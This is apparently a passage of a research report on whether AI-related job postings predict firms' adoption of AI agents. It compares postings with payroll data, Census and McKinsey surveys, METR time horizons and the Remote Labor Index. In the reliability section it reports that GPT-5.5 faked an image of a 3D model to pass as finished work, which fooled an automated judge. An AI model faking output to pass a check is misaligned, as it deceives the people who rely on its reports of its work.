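None of these studies identifies when a given firm started using AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, tried to infer this date from job postings. They searched 198.8 million US postings for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "LangChain", then used a language model to find those seeking someone to bring generative AI into the firm's own work. They treat the date of a firm's first posting for such a "GenAI integrator" as its adoption date. By March 2025, 10,433 of the 281,111 firms in the sample had adopted AI by this definition. These adopters were mostly large firms and held 16% of all positions.

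Hosseini and Lichtinger followed these firms' employees through LinkedIn profiles. Junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms from the first quarter of 2023 and was about 9% lower after six quarters. Senior employment showed no such break. When the researchers instead measured time from each firm's first integrator posting, junior employment began to fall after about two quarters and was 8% lower after eight quarters.

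Junior employment fell because hiring slowed, since fewer juniors left than before. Adopters hired about four fewer juniors per quarter. The paper calls this an 80% reduction, but apparently compares it with average hiring at all firms, most of which are much smaller than the adopters. Adopters hired roughly 15 juniors per quarter, so the cut was probably closer to 25% of their own junior hiring.

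The adoption date seems reasonably good at identifying which firms use generative AI. Between early 2021 and late 2024, the share of LinkedIn job descriptions that mentioned it rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and 0.7 points at other firms. The timing is much less certain. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that a firm may start using AI before it advertises for an integrator, or only several quarters later, and that their method misses employees who use AI tools on their own initiative. Some of the integrator postings also come from companies that install AI for clients.

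The order of events therefore remains unclear. If our retailer posted its integrator job in March and stopped hiring clerks in September, both signals would come before AI began issuing refunds unsupervised the following March. At a firm whose staff had already been using ChatGPT informally for a year, the same signals would come after AI use began. The data also end in March 2025, so they mostly reflect chatbots and early AI tools rather than agents.

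The decline also began oddly early. Judging by the monthly numbers, fewer than a fifth of the eventual adopters had posted an integrator job by the end of March 2023, yet junior employment across the group was already falling. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that ChatGPT changed firms' expectations, so they stopped hiring juniors for work they thought AI would soon do. Consistent with this, mentions of AI on companies' earnings calls tripled between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2023. If they are right, falling junior hiring was a leading indicator only of what managers expected. The researchers can't test the explanation directly, and they note that the decline may prove temporary if firms overestimated the technology.

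Their other result, that junior employment stayed flat until each firm's own adoption date, counts against this explanation. If firms had cut junior hiring in anticipation, the decline should have started earlier.

Adopters' total postings also fell relative to other firms', starting in early 2023. Liu and Webber, who also identify adopters from their job advertisements, found no reduction, probably because their data start in September 2023 and their method compares each firm with itself over time. A firm that cut its postings in early 2023 and kept them low would show no change in their data.

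### Young workers on the payroll

Payroll records show whether fewer advertisements led to fewer employees, without the problem of ghost jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll provider ADP. Its sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month, up to June 2026.

From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

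Employment fell because of reduced hiring rather than more departures, as it did at Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters. This is what one would expect after a fall in junior postings. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to assist with their work.

The gap for young workers barely shows up in total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the sample, and employment across all ages grew by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 6% overall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread job displacement. They also caution that the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and that they have not shown that AI caused it.

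Payrolls fall later than postings, because a firm has to stop advertising and then lose staff before its headcount shrinks. They are more useful for confirming that a fall in postings was real than for giving early warning of deployment.

### Interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom

A widely shared chart, described by Lodefalk (2026), shows US share prices rising by more than 70% after November 2022 while job openings fell by more than 30%. ChatGPT's release that month made AI an obvious possible cause, but the Federal Reserve was also raising interest rates steeply in 2022 and 2023, and technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring boom. Many of the jobs those companies had added, such as programming, are also highly exposed to AI.

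The timing of the early declines supports these rival explanations. The New York Fed found that postings for exposed occupations were weakening before ChatGPT was released. Cerina and colleagues found that junior postings in exposed occupations fell more than senior ones. But that gap opened in 2021–22, during the recovery from the pandemic, and did not change abruptly when ChatGPT was released. Differences in how suitable jobs were for remote work accounted for the gap that a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed to AI.

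There is good but inconclusive evidence against interest rates as the explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, their estimate for young workers hardly changed, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms that later adopted AI had not reacted more strongly than other firms to unexpected rate changes between 2015 and 2021, but none of those changes resembled the increases of 2022. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also finds a relative decline among young workers in exposed jobs, but concludes that its measure of interest-rate sensitivity is too weak to rule out monetary policy as a cause.

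If the decline in AI-exposed occupations were only a correction after unusually fast pandemic growth, it should have ended once they returned to normal. In the payroll data, they had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other occupations by November 2022. They then fell below it, so a simple correction can't explain the whole decline.

Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Without adjustments, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimate to 9 points. Also adjusting for remote work and interest rates reduces it to 8, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Graduates' jobs may have declined for some reason other than AI. But AI may also affect these jobs because it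 is good at what graduates learn, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

The hiring gap that opened after September 2025 is harder to attribute to the rate increases or the pandemic, since both were years in the past. The release of Claude Code 2.0 is therefore a better test than the release of ChatGPT, but it is only one event. Researchers could repeat the test with later agents, fixing the betas before each release. If the more exposed companies cut their postings each time, coincidence would be a much less plausible explanation.

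## How hiring data compare with surveys of AI adoption

The most direct way to find out whether firms use AI is to ask them. The U.S. Census Bureau does this every two weeks, and it also asks whether they expect to use AI within the next six months. Answers to the second question are an alternative to job postings as an early signal. Their accuracy is also easier to check, because they can be compared with the AI use that firms report to the Bureau six months later.

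### The Census Bureau's two-weekly survey

The Business Trends and Outlook Survey represents all American businesses with employees, except farms, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data* (2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the Census Bureau draws a sample of 1.2 million businesses each year and surveys 200,000 at a time, so each business receives a questionnaire every twelve weeks. In late 2025, about 20,000 businesses, roughly one in ten of those surveyed, answered each survey.

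The Census Bureau has asked about AI since September 2023 and has changed the wording twice. The original question covered AI used "in producing goods or services", which excluded simple tasks such as drafting emails. In November 2025 the Bureau extended it to "any of its business functions". Since 19 October 2026 it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) traces the second change to an executive order.

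| Wording | First used | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| "Producing goods or services" | September 2023 | About 9.6% in September 2025 |
| "Any of its business functions" | 17 November 2025 | 17.3% in mid-November 2025; 24.6% in early October 2026 |
| "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | 19 October 2026 | 24.2% in mid-October 2026; 25.0% by 1 November |

The first figure is calculated from growth rates that Allen reports, and the others come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's copy of the Census data. The first change of wording nearly doubled reported use. Allen finds that the increase ranged from 47% in professional services to 159% in manufacturing, which suggests that many manufacturers were using AI in the office rather than on the factory floor. The second change seems to have made little difference, since the figure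 often moves by half a point between surveys anyway.

AI use grew fastest in 2026 among large firms. In Willison's averages of six successive surveys, use at firms with 250 or more employees rose from around 30% early in the year to 40.7% in October. Among firms with one to four employees, it reached 23.3%.

None of these figures isolates agents. The earlier wordings listed "virtual agents" only as one example of AI, alongside voice recognition.

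### What firms expected and what they did

*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares businesses' expected AI use with actual use six months later. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that businesses' predictions were within two percentage points of actual use on average. Adoption was slower than expected at first, then faster, and recently close to expectations. TechInformed gives two examples from the paper. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026.

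An error of two points is large relative to actual adoption, since fewer than 10% of firms reported using AI for most of this period. A fairer test is whether the expectations were more accurate than a forecast of no change. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) reports that about 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025 and 21% expected to. The actual figure in late June 2026 was 21.7%, so the expectation missed by less than a point, while a forecast of no change would have missed by nearly four.

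Firms' expectations of their AI use have since been slightly too low. The highest expectation that the U.S. Census Bureau reported between December and May was 23%, and actual use had passed that level by September.

Answers to the question about expected use may also have signaled a turning point in actual use. EIG, an American think tank, found that expected use began to rise in August 2024, while actual use followed its earlier trend until it picked up at the beginning of 2025. That is a lead of about five months, but it has been observed only once. No one has shown a similar lead for job postings over AI adoption.

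However, these comparisons use totals, which can hide individual mistakes. Suppose 18 firms in 100 use AI and three more expect to. If those three drop their plans while three others unexpectedly start using AI, the forecast of 21 is right even though it was wrong about every new user. Highfill and Samuels found that accuracy varied greatly between industries, so some errors probably cancel out in the totals.

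The survey's six-month horizon can also make it miss plans that job postings reveal. The retailer advertised for an engineer a year before unsupervised refunds began, and a manager answering the survey that month might truthfully have said that the firm didn't expect to be using AI within six months. Surveys have the advantage for firms that buy finished products, because these firms can report a plan to use AI without ever advertising a related job. The German experiment described earlier fits this pattern, since employers raised their plans to adopt AI without posting more jobs.

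### Why 5.7% and 17% can both be right

Indeed Hiring Lab counts a firm as an AI adopter if it has at least one job posting on Indeed that mentions AI. On this measure, adoption by US firms rose from about 2% in 2018 to 5.7% in November 2025. In the same month, about 17% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI.

Much of the gap comes from what the Census question covers. Under the old wording, the Census figure was about 9.6% in September 2025, four percentage points above Indeed's. Roughly two-thirds of the gap therefore appeared when the Bureau began counting AI in any business function. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms that use AI most often use it in sales and marketing (52%), where they can apply it to tasks such as writing a newsletter without hiring anyone.

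Firm size explains where the remaining gap lies. Indeed ranked firms by their number of postings, as a rough measure of size.

| Firms by number of postings, 2025 | Share with at least one AI posting |
|---|---|
| Smallest third | 1.3% |
| Middle third | 2.0% |
| Largest third | 11.1% |
| Largest 1% | 49.9% |

The largest third of firms were more than eight times as likely as the smallest third to have an AI posting. But in the Census survey, firms with 250 or more employees are less than twice as likely to use AI as those with one to four. Small firms that use AI are therefore mostly missing from the posting data. A four-person dental practice may advertise one job every few years, and Indeed's measure leaves it out in any year it advertises nothing.

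The gap seems to reverse among the largest firms. Half of Indeed's top 1% had an AI posting in 2025, while only about 30% of firms with 250 or more employees told the Census Bureau early in 2026 that they used AI. Firms of that size make up 0.9% of American firms, but Indeed's top 1% are the heaviest recruiters among firms that advertise, so they are probably much larger on average. A company with thousands of postings also counts as an adopter if just one of them contains a slogan about AI. And the person who fills in the Census form at a large company may not know about every department's use of AI.

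Firms can also buy AI without hiring anyone to run it, and these purchases do not appear in job advertisements. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of businesses in the transaction records of the payments company Ramp paid for an AI product in September 2026. A single chatbot subscription is enough to count. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, applies this figure to all businesses, but Ramp's customers are not a random sample.

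### One per cent of firms, 90% of AI postings

In Indeed's 2025 data, 1% of hiring firms placed almost 90% of AI postings, partly because large firms advertise more jobs of every kind. The share of postings that mention AI still mostly reflects the plans of a small group of large employers, while the Census percentage gives a dental practice the same weight as Amazon.

Whether hiring data or surveys are better depends on the forecast. Firms with 250 or more employees have 56% of American jobs, according to Allen, so a forecaster who wants to know how much work agents will do has good reason to watch large employers. The posting share is close to useless for forecasting how many firms will use agents.

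Indeed also found that average intensity, the AI share of an adopting firm's postings, rose from 25% in 2018 to 41% in late 2025. The average appears to count every firm equally, so a firm with two postings, one of which mentions AI, contributes 50%. The rise therefore does not necessarily show that firms are reorganising themselves around AI.

### Surveys that ask about agents

The consultancy McKinsey runs the most detailed survey of agent use. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) asked respondents how far their organisations had got in adopting agents, which they define as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously.

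| Stage of agent use | Revenue of $1 billion or more, 2025 | Same, 2026 | Smaller organisations, 2025 | Same, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 30% | 27% | 42% | 41% |
| Experimenting or piloting | 43% | 33% | 37% | 37% |
| Scaling | 27% | 40% | 21% | 22% |

At large organisations, most of the growth came from trials turning into wider use rather than from newcomers. If the two years' samples are comparable and no organisation reduced its use, up to 30% of the large organisations running trials in 2025 had begun scaling agents a year later (13 of 43 percentage points), compared with almost none of the smaller ones. A trial is therefore a modest signal of wider use within a year at a large company, and a very poor one at a small company.

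Respondents also count as "scaling" if they are scaling agents in just one function, and IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that no single function exceeded 12% across all respondents. IT ranked first, followed by knowledge management at 11% and software engineering at 10%. The stages also don't record whether people supervise the agents. A bank could roll out an agent to every branch and still have staff approve each action, so some of the 40% would not meet the definition of autonomous deployment.

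Official surveys have found far fewer agents. *AI Adoption Research*, carried out by Technopolis Group and IFF Research for the British government's technology department (DSIT), treated agentic AI as a separate technology. The researchers interviewed 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025. Technopolis reports that 16% of businesses used AI and that agents were the least common type. Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026) puts agent use at 7% of those adopters, or about 1% of all British businesses.

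McKinsey's figure for the same year was 21% even among smaller organisations, and it counted only those already scaling agents. Part of the difference is that McKinsey counts an organisation with $900 million in revenue as "smaller", whereas most British businesses have only a few employees. People who choose to answer a consultancy's questionnaire about AI are probably also more interested in it than business owners who answer a phone survey.

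British adoption of AI in general has since doubled. Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, reports that it reached 32% in the second wave of the government survey. A figure for agents from early 2025 is therefore a baseline, not an estimate of current adoption.

The ONS does not list agents among the AI technologies in its survey, but it does ask how extensively businesses use AI. In June 2026, 10% of AI-using businesses with ten or more employees said they used it extensively. Since late 2023, the share of businesses using any AI had almost tripled, but the average number of AI technologies per adopter had risen only from 1.4 to 1.6.

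### Who answers, and who is asking

Estimates of AI adoption for the same country at about the same time depend heavily on who answers. The table includes the three surveys Allen compares, and adds Indeed's measure and the employment-weighted Census figure from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. In that Census figure, a firm with 1,000 workers counts a hundred times as much as a firm with ten.

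| US measure, late 2025 | Who supplies the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indeed | Employers, through their advertisements | 5.7% of hiring firms |
| Census Bureau | A respondent at each firm | 18% of firms |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | The same | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individual workers | 41% use generative AI at work |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | 78%, weighted by employment |

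Allen thinks differences in sampling, especially the mix of small and large firms, are probably the main reason the surveys disagree. But weighting the Census answers by employment closes only 14 points of their 60-point gap with the executives' answers, so most of the gap must have other causes, such as what respondents count as use and how much they know. Lack of knowledge is probably a minor cause, since only 10–11% of Census respondents answered "do not know".

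Executives seem to count even very light use as AI adoption. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and 69% of firms reported using AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

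Allen also suspects that senior leaders now feel pressure to report AI use as evidence of efficiency. McKinsey's survey gives some reason to distrust what managers say about the consequences of AI. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only about half that share reported that it had. Unlike the Census Bureau, McKinsey also has a commercial interest, because it sells advice on adopting AI and benefits if readers think their competitors are ahead. Ramp and Indeed, which sells job advertising, have commercial interests too, but their figures come from records instead of opinions.

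Employers can exaggerate their use of AI in job advertisements to look modern, because the advertisements are public. They have less reason to do so in a Census survey, since nobody outside the Bureau sees an individual firm's answer. But an employer that advertises for someone to use a named tool, such as LangGraph, will have to pay that person, whereas answering "yes" on a survey commits it to no spending. A specific posting is therefore probably more credible than a survey answer, and a vague one less so.

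Faster publication is a weak reason to prefer job postings to surveys, at least in the United States. The Bureau published its results for the two weeks to 4 October on 22 October, and Lightcast needs a day or two for most advertisements, so the difference is about two weeks. Postings can give months of warning only if firms advertise months before they use AI.

Other surveys are slower. McKinsey finished collecting answers on 8 June and published on 25 August. The second British government survey, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), took longer still. Interviewers spoke to 3,503 businesses between 7 January and 21 April, and the results came out at the end of October. Job postings have a real speed advantage over a survey like that.

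### An untested question of timing

No study appears to show AI postings rising before survey-measured adoption in the same industries or firms. Liu and Webber combined the two kinds of data, but they examined the reverse order, whether adoption preceded a change in total postings. National totals can't show whether AI postings lead adoption, because both series have mostly risen and almost any two rising series will seem to predict each other.

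Published figures allow a rough test of whether job postings predict AI adoption. Stanford HAI reports the share of postings in each industry that list AI skills, and the Census Bureau reports AI use by sector. A researcher could rank sectors by how much their AI posting share grew between 2024 and 2025, then check whether the same sectors had the largest increases in reported use from November 2025 to October 2026. Ranking the sectors by the growth that firms expected would show whether the survey question predicted those increases better. With only about twenty sectors, the result would be suggestive at most.

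Monthly postings for narrower industries would allow a proper test, though a researcher would probably have to buy them:

use in six months = constant + (a × use now) + (b × expected use now) + (c × AI posting share now) + industry and month effects + unexplained remainder

If c is clearly above zero, postings contain some information about later AI use that current use and firms' own expectations do not. The researcher should then also test whether current use predicts later AI postings, since both could be true. The postings would have to come from copies saved at the time, because Lightcast retags old advertisements with new skills. The two main wordings of the Census question would also need separate analysis. The second was used for only eleven months, so a test of whether postings predict use six months later would have only about five months of starting points.

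The Census Bureau could match its survey respondents to their job advertisements. If about 5.5% of firms have an AI posting in a year, as in Liu and Webber's data, each survey of 20,000 firms would include at most about 1,100 of them. Among firms that said they did not use AI, the Bureau could compare the share that had started using it 24 weeks later, with and without such a posting. No one has measured either share.

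Even this would only show whether postings predict AI use in general. To test whether they predict autonomous deployment, the Bureau would have to ask firms if any of their AI systems complete work without a person approving each action.

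## How hiring data compare with benchmark trends

Job postings and surveys describe what employers are doing or plan to do, while capability benchmarks measure how many tasks in a fixed set an AI model completes. Benchmarks should give earlier warning than postings, because a model has to be able to process refunds before a retailer can rely on it to do so, and because developers publish many scores on the day they release a model. But the time between capability and deployment varies widely from firm to firm, often for reasons that have little to do with the model.

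### How METR calculates a time horizon

Probably the best-known benchmark trend is the time horizon, which METR proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the geometric mean of the successful attempts gives the task's length. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. In a simple form, the curve is

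chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^s)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and s controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If h is 8 hours and s is 1, the agent has an 80% chance at a two-hour task and a 20% chance at a 32-hour task. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

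In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, so over a year it grows by a factor of

2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

At that rate, 27 hours would become about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

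The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. The pseudonymous researcher ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

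Equal percentage increases in AI time horizons don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Even people who work on the benchmark have struggled to forecast it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, though the estimate was very uncertain (5.3 to 66 hours) because the model could already do most of the longest tasks in the task set used then. In March, Cotra judged the January forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities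 (again)*, 2026). November's estimate of 27 hours is close to the January forecast, but it comes from harder tasks, so it doesn't show which guess was better.

### Why a long horizon is not a job

A 50% success rate is far too low for refunds. A retailer might want the agent to be right 99% of the time. On the invented curve above, an agent with an eight-hour horizon reaches 99% only on tasks of about five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

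An agent that succeeds 50% of the time on average can also be reliable on some tasks. METR reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who could identify in advance the tasks it always completes could assign them to it without waiting for a better model.

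The bias towards software is harder to correct. METR found that time horizons in other fields are growing at similar rates but differ greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its human testers also resemble new hires or freelancers, who take longer than an employee who already knows the project. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who share the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR agrees that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate every job, since most jobs involve other people and have no automatic test of success.

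Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. But newer models were "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from clearly below it a year earlier.

### Benchmarks closer to paid work

The Remote Labor Index, created by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests agents on real freelance projects, such as designing a ring, drawing a floor plan or animating an advertisement. It contains 240 projects in 23 fields, worth more than $140,000 in total, according to Epoch AI. Scale AI reports that the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's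 work to be at least as good.

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The scores up to July come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the November score from Anthropic's own comparisons, along with scores of about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The leading score has risen more than sixteenfold in about a year.

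The index also shows that time horizons transfer poorly to other work. Agents did no worse on projects that took people longer. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but produced in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety concluded that it could not calculate a meaningful time horizon from these projects.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the index and two similar benchmarks, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but warn that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job. A freelance brief comes with its files and instructions, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants and whom to ask.

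Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the organisation's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its general index of AI capability.

### An interval with no fixed length

A firm can deploy an agent only when several conditions hold at once, so the slowest one sets the date:

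deployment date = latest date on which any necessary condition is met

The invented example below compares our retailer with a rival whose order records are in better shape.

| Condition | Our retailer | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| A model can handle refunds | January | January |
| A refund costs less than a clerk's time | January | January |
| The agent works with the order and payment systems | October | February |
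| Managers accept its error rate | Following March | April |
| **Interval from capability to unsupervised use** | **14 months** | **3 months** |

If the same model had come out six months earlier, our retailer might still have finished connecting its systems in October. In that case, the benchmark's lead time before deployment would have been six months longer. A firm that has everything else ready, however, could deploy within days of a better model's release.

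It is also hard to date when models became able to do a given task. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how well AI did over 6,000 text-based job tasks. They found that performance mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once, with few sudden jumps in particular kinds of work. Models may therefore have become able to handle refunds gradually, by making fewer mistakes over time, rather than in a particular month.

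AI systems can often do more than they are used for, as Anthropic concluded when it compared Claude Code sessions with METR's estimates. Tesla's cars show this gap more clearly, since they carried passengers without a driver in Texas but still had drivers in California, where Tesla lacked the permits to remove them.

Firms can also deploy agents that score poorly on broad benchmarks. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 27% of large organisations were already scaling agents in at least one function. When the Remote Labor Index benchmark was published, the best agent could complete only one in forty of its freelance projects. Firms can use an agent for the parts of their work that it does well, even if it can't complete a whole project. Some may also have deployed agents that weren't good enough.

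### Which obstacles show up in hiring

Reliability, integration with company systems, liability, regulation and cost all affect how long the interval lasts, but some lead to more hiring than others.

| Obstacle | Job a firm might advertise | Trace in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Tester, or reviewer of the agent's decisions | Moderate |
| Integration | Engineer to connect the agent to company systems | Strong |
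| Liability | Auditor or compliance officer for AI | Weak |
| Regulation | Specialist in permits or safety | Weak |
| Cost | Usually none | Almost none |

Integration shows up most clearly in hiring data because it takes skilled people months. It accounts for much of the demand for forward-deployed engineers. A job posting for someone to connect an agent to a payment system also shows which condition for deployment the firm hasn't yet met, which no benchmark can show.

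Reliability problems create jobs too, partly because AI can't yet check its own work well enough. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The judge then put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, while human evaluators put it at 6.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D file. A firm that relied on such a judge would approve a lot of bad work, so it has reason to hire human reviewers. If the firm later advertises fewer reviewer jobs, it might have come to trust the agent or might have stopped using it.

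Liability and regulation are harder to track through job postings. If a retailer's AI agent pays fraudulent claims, the retailer bears the loss, but its existing lawyers and insurers can handle it without a new hire. One compliance officer can also cover many agents. Permit filings and the rules themselves are better sources on regulation, as they were for Tesla's robotaxis in Nevada.

Cost can stop a deployment without affecting job postings. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per freelance project. At the model's 15.8% success rate, each acceptable result cost at most about $950 ($150 ÷ 0.158), nearly five times the median price of a human freelancer. This maximum falls quickly as models improve. With the same allowance, it would be about $360 at Fable 5.2's success rate.

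Cost and delay can also rule out the best model for everyday work. Fable 5.2 at its highest setting averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per task on a set of general benchmarks (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). A retailer would not spend that much on a $50 refund, which a much cheaper model could presumably handle. Prices can also change suddenly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced lower prices than for the previous versions, and a cut like this could make an agent worthwhile for thousands of firms without any of them posting a job.

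### Can postings keep up with the models?

Job postings differ between firms, which makes them useful alongside benchmarks. A model's time horizon is the same for a hospital as for a retailer, so it can't explain why one deploys agents a year before the other. Postings might, because they show which employers are working on the obstacles to deployment. They are therefore more useful for judging where a kind of work will be automated first, though benchmarks are more useful for judging when automating it becomes possible.

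The main objection is that models now improve faster than firms can hire. Our retailer advertised in March, and its engineer started in June. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the models' time horizon grew by nearly 80% over those three months, and by the following March, when unsupervised refunds began, it would be ten times as long as when the job was advertised. Suppose the advertisement asked for someone to write rules for the cases that the model got wrong. By June, a new model might need half as many rules, or the retailer might cancel the vacancy and buy a finished agent. Either way, deployment would come sooner than the posting suggested.

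This objection is strong where the model's limited ability holds a firm back. It is weaker where the model is already good enough, as it was at our retailer, because a better model doesn't by itself repair the order database or persuade a cautious manager. Postings about integration could even become more informative as models improve, since fewer firms would be waiting for a more capable model and more would be held back by obstacles like these.

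AI may also speed up integration. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and Google claims that its AI can do some of a forward-deployed engineer's work. If that becomes normal, integration will take less time and fewer people, and hiring for integration work, the most useful hiring signal, will become less informative.

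### Forecasts from benchmark scores

No published study seems to have tested whether benchmark scores predict firms' adoption of AI or suppliers' revenue. About 17% of American firms told the Census Bureau in November 2025 that they used AI, and about 25% said so a year later. If adoption had grown in proportion to the time horizon, the share would now be more than 170%, so simple extrapolation doesn't work. A sensible forecast would need a curve that levels off below 100%, and nobody has established how to include the time horizon in it.

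The nearest thing to a test compares benchmark results with performance on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts models' scores on Epoch's capability index into estimated METR time horizons and compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

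These gaps suggest that forecasters who take benchmark horizons at face value will expect autonomous work too early. But some of the discrepancy could come from converting one index into another, and some real research tasks may be impossible for anyone to complete. Research at an AI company is also much less predictable than routine office work such as processing refunds, where the gap could be far smaller.

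A more direct test would rank the 23 fields in the Remote Labor Index by how much their automation rates rose, then check whether clients later advertised fewer freelance projects in the fields with the largest increases. But each field has only about ten projects, so one extra success would raise its rate by about ten percentage points, and the ranking would be mostly noise. The benchmark would need several times as many projects for this test to be useful.

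## Records of actual agent use, and a test of which series moves first

Suppliers of AI models log every request, so their records measure use more directly than surveys or job postings do. Most of these logs don't show whether a person approved each action, so they measure agent use rather than autonomous deployment. They are still the best available check on whether hiring for agent-related jobs comes before the agents are used.

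### The rise of tool calls on OpenRouter

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, the study that inferred companies' exposure to agents from their share prices, also contains a monthly series of agent use on OpenRouter. Agentic tokens are those in responses that end with a tool call.

| Month | Agentic share of tokens | Agentic tokens, in trillions | All tokens, in trillions |
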